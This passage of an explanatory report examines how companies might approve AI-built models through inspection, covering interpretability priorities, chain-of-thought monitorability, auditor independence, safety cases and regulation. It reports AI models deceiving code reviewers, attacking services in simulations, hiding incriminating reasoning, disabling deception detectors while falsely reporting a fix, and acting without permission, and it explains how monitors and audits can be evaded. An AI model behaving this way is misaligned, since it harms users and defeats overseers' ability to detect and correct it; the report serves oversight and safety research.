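The September assessment left out another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. But Anthropic included behaviour from that incident in a simulated exercise that tested whether models would publish malicious packages, attack outside services or deceive people reviewing code. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true. The lower rates are encouraging, but they don't show what these models would do on the real internet.

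Anthropic later published a separate assessment of the Institute's incident. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cites both assessments as examples of his team's growing work investigating misbehaviour. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what influenced its decision.

### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which recommended reading models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave. The researchers acknowledged that this would miss some misbehaviour. They also warned that the ability to monitor models this way might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

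Recent models give some support to that warning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do more of a task internally has less need to write down the steps that a monitor would look for. The trend is not inevitable, since developers might be able to train models to reason more openly, but it weakens the evidence Anthropic's investigators relied on most.

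Training can also damage this evidence by accident. If the process that rewards a model has access to its written reasoning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts without changing its behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic made this kind of mistake more than once. Redwood warns that misleading reasoning might then cause investigators to mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident.

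Redwood Research also points out that if a company uses such a model's reasoning to start training a later one, the later model may partly inherit the tendency to conceal. This would be a serious concern for a model that writes training data for its successor. But Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't depend much on being able to monitor the reasoning, so the mistakes damaged its safety claims less than they might have.

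### A change in research priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how those components work together. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research that describes models' thinking at different levels of detail. Its projects include detecting misalignment that models don't put into words, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and studying how models generalise from their training.

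Lindsey argues that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour, to catch it during training and use, and to predict how training will affect future models. Lindsey also argues that the decline in monitorability makes it more urgent to develop monitors that read activations directly, and that the recent incidents have created a need for investigations whose results the company can explain to the public.

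Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues, described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. In a talk at about the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the case studies that had influenced him. OpenAI's work on "misaligned persona" features was similarly practical.

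The new priorities suit an inspector with a specific concern, such as whether a model is hiding uncertainty or has learned to exploit its tests. They are less immediately useful for verifying that nothing else important has changed, which would require the more complete understanding both teams originally sought.

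## What an approval based on inspection requires

The engineer with the new chatbot has to decide on partial evidence, and the value of that evidence depends on both the tools and how the inspection was run. Even an excellent probe is useless if someone ran it on the wrong version of the model, or if the agent that retrained the chatbot could edit the probe's output.

### The right model and reliable records

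An inspection result applies to one set of weights. A company can identify those weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string. If the inspector records the hash and the company's servers recalculate it before they load the model, a mismatch will reveal any substitution. This check takes very little effort, but it covers only the weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its benchmark score without changing any weights, so the record should also include the model's instructions, its tools and the program around it.

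Repeating the inspection whenever the system changes takes the most work. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hopes to build future models by further training the same base model. Those models would share much of their history with the rejected one, but each would need its own inspection.

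An inspection just before public release may also come too late. Bodkin and colleagues note that some of the most prominent recent incidents involved models that companies used only internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. For a model that will help build its successor, the review before internal use matters most, because the model may have written training data long before any customer sees it.

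The designing system must also have no control over the inspection tools or their logs. One of the saboteurs that Anthropic trained disabled the functions that detect deception and reported that it had fixed the program. In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI also recommends that companies be able to trace every later use of a model that proves to be misaligned, such as generating data or grading answers. Without such a record, an engineer who found a fault in the designing system would not know which other models the fault had affected.

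Secure storage is not enough if the designing system can choose which texts the inspector examines or write the only summary the engineer reads. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes testing a company's controls through "oversight red-teaming", in which the company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate test results in an isolated copy of its research environment. The company then reports the percentage of these actions that its oversight caught. Building a realistic copy takes considerable work, and the result doesn't show how often a model would attempt sabotage without instructions.

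The AI system that interprets the evidence must also be trustworthy. In 2024 Anthropic sketched a safety case based on interpretability, in which a weaker model labelled the target model's features. Tests had found no sign that this weaker model was capable of sabotage. But it might be unable to understand the subtlest features, and a model that could understand them might also be able to undermine the inspection, so someone would have to check that model too. Anthropic suggested that weaker models might still do part of the work, leaving the hardest cases to people.

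### Keeping some checks out of training

Training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable. In its sketch, Anthropic therefore kept the features used for monitoring out of training. OpenAI's guidelines similarly recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score the model during training.

Developers still have reasonable grounds for using internal signals in training. One of the best methods in the April study of automated researchers relied on a direction in the model's hidden layers, and August's best method for reducing sycophancy relied on activation steering. A complete ban would have excluded both. A developer who discovers during training that a model is becoming deceptive also has good reason to act immediately. Anthropic acknowledged that its ban could have significant drawbacks and that a weaker rule might be enough.

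A company could compromise by reserving some tools and test cases for the final audit and letting the designing system use the rest. The designing system would declare which internal signals it had used, and a monitor would check the declaration against its code, as a monitor did with the agents' papers in August. The company would lose some useful information during training. It would also have to judge how much a reserved tool needs to differ from those used in training, since two probes for sycophancy may respond to much the same thing. The engineer should give more weight to a reserved check than to one used in training, but shouldn't assume that the two are completely independent.

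### An auditor that makes different mistakes

An AI auditor adds little if it overlooks the same flaws as the designing system. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a way to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure compares their agreement with what their accuracy alone would produce:

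κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 1.3 per cent. They would therefore be expected to agree on 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 82 per cent, κ is (0.82 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.48. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than their accuracy predicts, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

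Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. When a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if the two had different knowledge. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, as did the later analysis of more than 350 models mentioned earlier. Much of the evidence in both studies comes from questions with known answers.

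Shared errors are especially harmful if the designing system checks its own work first, because the auditor then sees only the flaws that the designer missed. Suppose a designing system introduces 100 flaws in its drafts and corrects 80 of them. An auditor that catches 80 per cent of flaws should find about 16 of the remaining 20 if its errors are independent of the designer's. But if the two share errors, the auditor might be able to find 74 of the 80 flaws that the designer corrected and only 6 of the 20 that it missed. Its score on all 100 flaws would still be 80 per cent, yet 14 flaws would get through instead of 4.

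A weaker auditor with different blind spots could do better. If it caught half of all flaws, including half of those that the designer misses, 10 would get through. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company should measure auditors on flaws that its designing systems have missed, such as those behind past incidents. Anthropic did this when it tested its automated code reviewer on old bugs. Flaws that people plant for the test may make an auditor look better than it is.

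A company can also try an auditor from another developer, though this may mean sharing confidential code. It can give the auditor evidence that the designing system didn't write, such as activations. Neither step guarantees independence, because models from different developers learn from much of the same text.

### People who understand what they approve

Human reviewers may have different blind spots, but that helps only if they look closely enough to understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. Humans continued to review about 80 per cent of changes without detected AI use,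 but that share fell below 30 per cent among accounts that submitted at least 300 changes in a quarter, usually through automated tools.

Fewer comments could also mean that the code needed less correction, and public projects may not resemble work inside the leading companies. But the figures show why a recorded approval is weak evidence that the reviewer understood the change.

Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits are meant to test this directly. Auditors study a piece of work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The team spends up to about 90 minutes explaining what it did and why. Its members can use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions. Different people may answer different questions, but somebody must understand each important aspect of the work. The auditors also look for evidence that the team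 had this understanding when it approved the work.

If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has filled the gap. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything. The results don't affect individual performance reviews, so employees have less reason to hide what they don't know. For the chatbot, auditors might ask why the agent changed the scoring formula, or how often the user is right in its practice dialogues. An engineer who had to be ready for such questions would probably have noticed that the user was always wrong.

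The proposal relies partly on random sampling. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90. Sampling can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding with fairly few audits, but it will often miss a single change that nobody understood. An approval that depends on people understanding a particular change needs an audit of that change.

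Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits. They estimate that the pilot would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours combined, and the company's staff about 150 hours. No leading company has tried it. The grading rules are untested, and if every team passed, it would be unclear whether the teams understood their work or the audit was too easy.

The proposal asks for little knowledge of a model's internals, and it also doesn't count errors of scientific judgement as failures. Both are gaps when an approval depends on interpretability. A team could pass while placing too much trust in a feature that would also appear in a random network. A company could address this by auditing the inspection itself, which would require someone to explain which controls the inspectors ran, which planted behaviours the tools missed, and what result would have led the inspectors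 to reject the model.

#### Measuring oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes ways to follow oversight across a whole company. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. AI could narrow the gap by giving people better tools and more time, or widen it by producing more work than they can check. Six of the paper's 14 measures bear most directly on an approval:

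| Measure | What the company records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage that its checks catch | Doesn't show whether models would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-written work, how people reviewed it, and how long the defects went unnoticed | Existing checks may be better at finding human errors |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Undetected attempts don't count |
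| High-stakes decisions | How much AI contributed to choices such as starting a training run | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI work | Time spent is a poor guide to quality, and tracking it raises privacy concerns |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI systems can take with or without human approval | Teams must agree on which actions matter and keep the list current |

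These measures are most useful together. A fall in reported defects would be good news if reviewers were still spending as much time on each piece of work, but if they were spending half as much, they might only be missing more defects. According to the paper, it would be especially concerning if AI took on more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased.

Most of these measures are still proposals, and companies would first have to settle basic questions such as what counts as a defect in a research result. Bodkin and colleagues also object that such measures don't tell a company when to stop. Their audits have a stopping rule, but nobody has shown that it would stop the right projects.

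### A safety case for one change

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965. Making a safety case forces the people in charge to state their claims and explain why the evidence supports them.

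Anthropic's 2024 sketches were an early attempt to apply the method to a model that might be capable of sabotage. In the interpretability version, developers would train SAEs on every layer, identify features connected with deception or harmful plans, and monitor them during use. If one of the most worrying features activated, the system would end the session. The developers would first test this monitoring on three models they had trained to misbehave. The features would have to activate whenever those models misbehaved, and switching them off would have to stop the misbehaviour.

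Anthropic knew that the sketch had serious problems. A feature for harmful plans might activate whenever the model wrote about a villain like Voldemort, and the SAEs might not learn the feature that mattered. To deal with missing features, the developers would measure how few training examples could plant a backdoor, then train the SAEs on enough data to learn features that rare. Anthropic doubted that the experiment would give a practical answer. Most SAE designs were later found to recover less than a tenth of the known features when some were rare, which gives more reason for doubt. Anthropic thought none of its sketches fully succeeded.

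Under the guidelines mentioned above, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), a company would write a safety case before it began reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the training. The managers responsible for the training would be held accountable in their performance reviews for any incident, and the training would pause automatically if nobody responded to an urgent safety alert in time.

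The guidelines don't cover internal or public use. According to The Indian Express, they rely on training that doesn't reward cheating, containment and monitoring. A company would also limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and stop if the model exceeded those limits. The newspaper doesn't list inspecting activations among the measures. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November OpenAI said it had introduced them.

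Feakins and colleagues criticise the way AI researchers have adapted the method, mainly because the adapted version concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not only because it didn't crash in tests. A proper safety case should follow a system from the start of development until it goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", in which people write the safety case to justify a decision they have already made.

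The engineer might claim that replacing the old chatbot with the new one, in a public chat service where it has no access to tools, will not increase the risk of serious harm. Five narrower claims support this claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is about this model | Matching hashes, and write-once logs of the data, code and rejected candidates | The agent couldn't change the logging system | A different hash or a missing log |
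| It corrects statements because they are false | Tests on new subjects with users who are right and users who are wrong, and an experiment that suppresses the "falsehood" feature | The feature is learned and isn't an artefact of the tool | It contradicts correct users more often than the old chatbot did |
| Nothing else important changed | A comparison of both chatbots' answers, next-word probabilities and activations on real requests | Future requests will be similar, and the old chatbot was acceptable | An important difference that nobody can explain |
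| It has no new harmful hidden behaviour | Auditors using reserved tools find none, but do find most behaviours planted in copies of this chatbot | Real flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones | The auditors miss the planted behaviours |
| The company can limit the damage if it is wrong | Monitoring during use, and a copy of the old chatbot ready to restore | Serious harm would be noticeable and reversible | Harm that spreads before anyone notices |

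The engineer should write down the last column before seeing any results, when there is less temptation to explain away a bad one.

The table also shows where the argument is weak. Suppose the comparison covers 1,000 requests and finds no seriously harmful answers. If those requests are a random sample of real use, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. In a service with a million conversations a day, that could still mean almost 3,000 seriously harmful answers. The comparison is therefore good evidence against common side effects, but it gives almost no evidence about whether there is a rare trigger.

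The search for hidden behaviour is meant to cover rare triggers, but it doesn't provide enough assurance by itself. If the auditors find half of the planted behaviours, a clean result only cuts a small risk roughly in half. The case for approval therefore depends heavily on the company's ability to limit the damage. That ability may be good enough in a chat service without tools, because people can report bad answers and the company can restore the old chatbot within minutes.

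The same evidence would not justify using the chatbot to write training data for its successor. A hidden flaw might pass into the new model through data that looked harmless, and restoring the old chatbot would not remove the flaw from the new model. The claim about limiting damage would then fail, so the engineer would need much stronger evidence that the chatbot had no hidden behaviour. Current tools can't provide that evidence. An approval should therefore state the use it covers and lapse if the company retrains the chatbot, gives it new tools or assigns it different work.

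### What laws and commitments require

Dean Ball, writing in February 2026, found no American rule requiring developers to explain or test AI systems engineered by other AI systems. His Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* describes the two state laws that come closest, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to document how they assess and address catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. The developers choose their own methods, and neither law provides for anyone to check that the developers follow them.

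These laws do apply to some models that the public never uses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, covers some internal models that might get around human oversight. A successor used only for research could be one of them.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. They also mention the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) as reasons developers are adopting more formal processes. They don't identify a duty to inspect a model's internals in either one, but they were looking for rules about human understanding, so such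 a duty may exist.

Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could have all of these without anyone examining a model's activations.

The clearest commitment to inspect internals is in OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training and find faults in it, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

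Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and its plan resembles part of a safety case. It will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

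thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. The agreements are also a pilot, and no law obliges OpenAI to renew them. They are still a considerable advance on an audit in which the company supplies both the model and the only account of how it was made.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a company show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. For the first such level, the test would focus on how well people can monitor the models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

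#### The case against mandating inspection now

Ball opposed mandatory standards for explaining and testing such systems, though he thought the subject was important. He doubted that officials could design good standards and thought a poor attempt would probably make safety practices worse. He also expected advanced AI to change what inspection can do and what people want from it, so a rule written in 2026 might soon be obsolete.

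The history of interpretability gives this argument some support. A law written in 2024 might well have required SAEs, which Google DeepMind made a lower priority in 2025. A legal requirement could also encourage companies to treat a clean scan as proof of safety, though no current tool can justify doing so.

But Ball's argument applies mainly to laws that prescribe a method. He wanted independent auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety policies, and he compared the existing system to a law requiring Walmart to publish its accounts but not to have them audited. Using an AI tool, he roughly estimated that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1 per cent of revenue on average. Auditing an AI developer might cost more, because few people have the necessary skills and the work changes quickly.

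Some political circumstances have also changed since February. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A company's support weakens the idea that all developers would resist such rules, though it doesn't show that officials could write good ones.

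A law could require developers to state which inspections they carried out, how often those inspections find planted flaws, and what result would have stopped the release, without prescribing a method. Auditors could then check the answers. But unlike financial auditors, who can rely on accepted accounting principles, AI auditors have no agreed standard for what detection rate is good enough for a given use. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could start by working on that standard.
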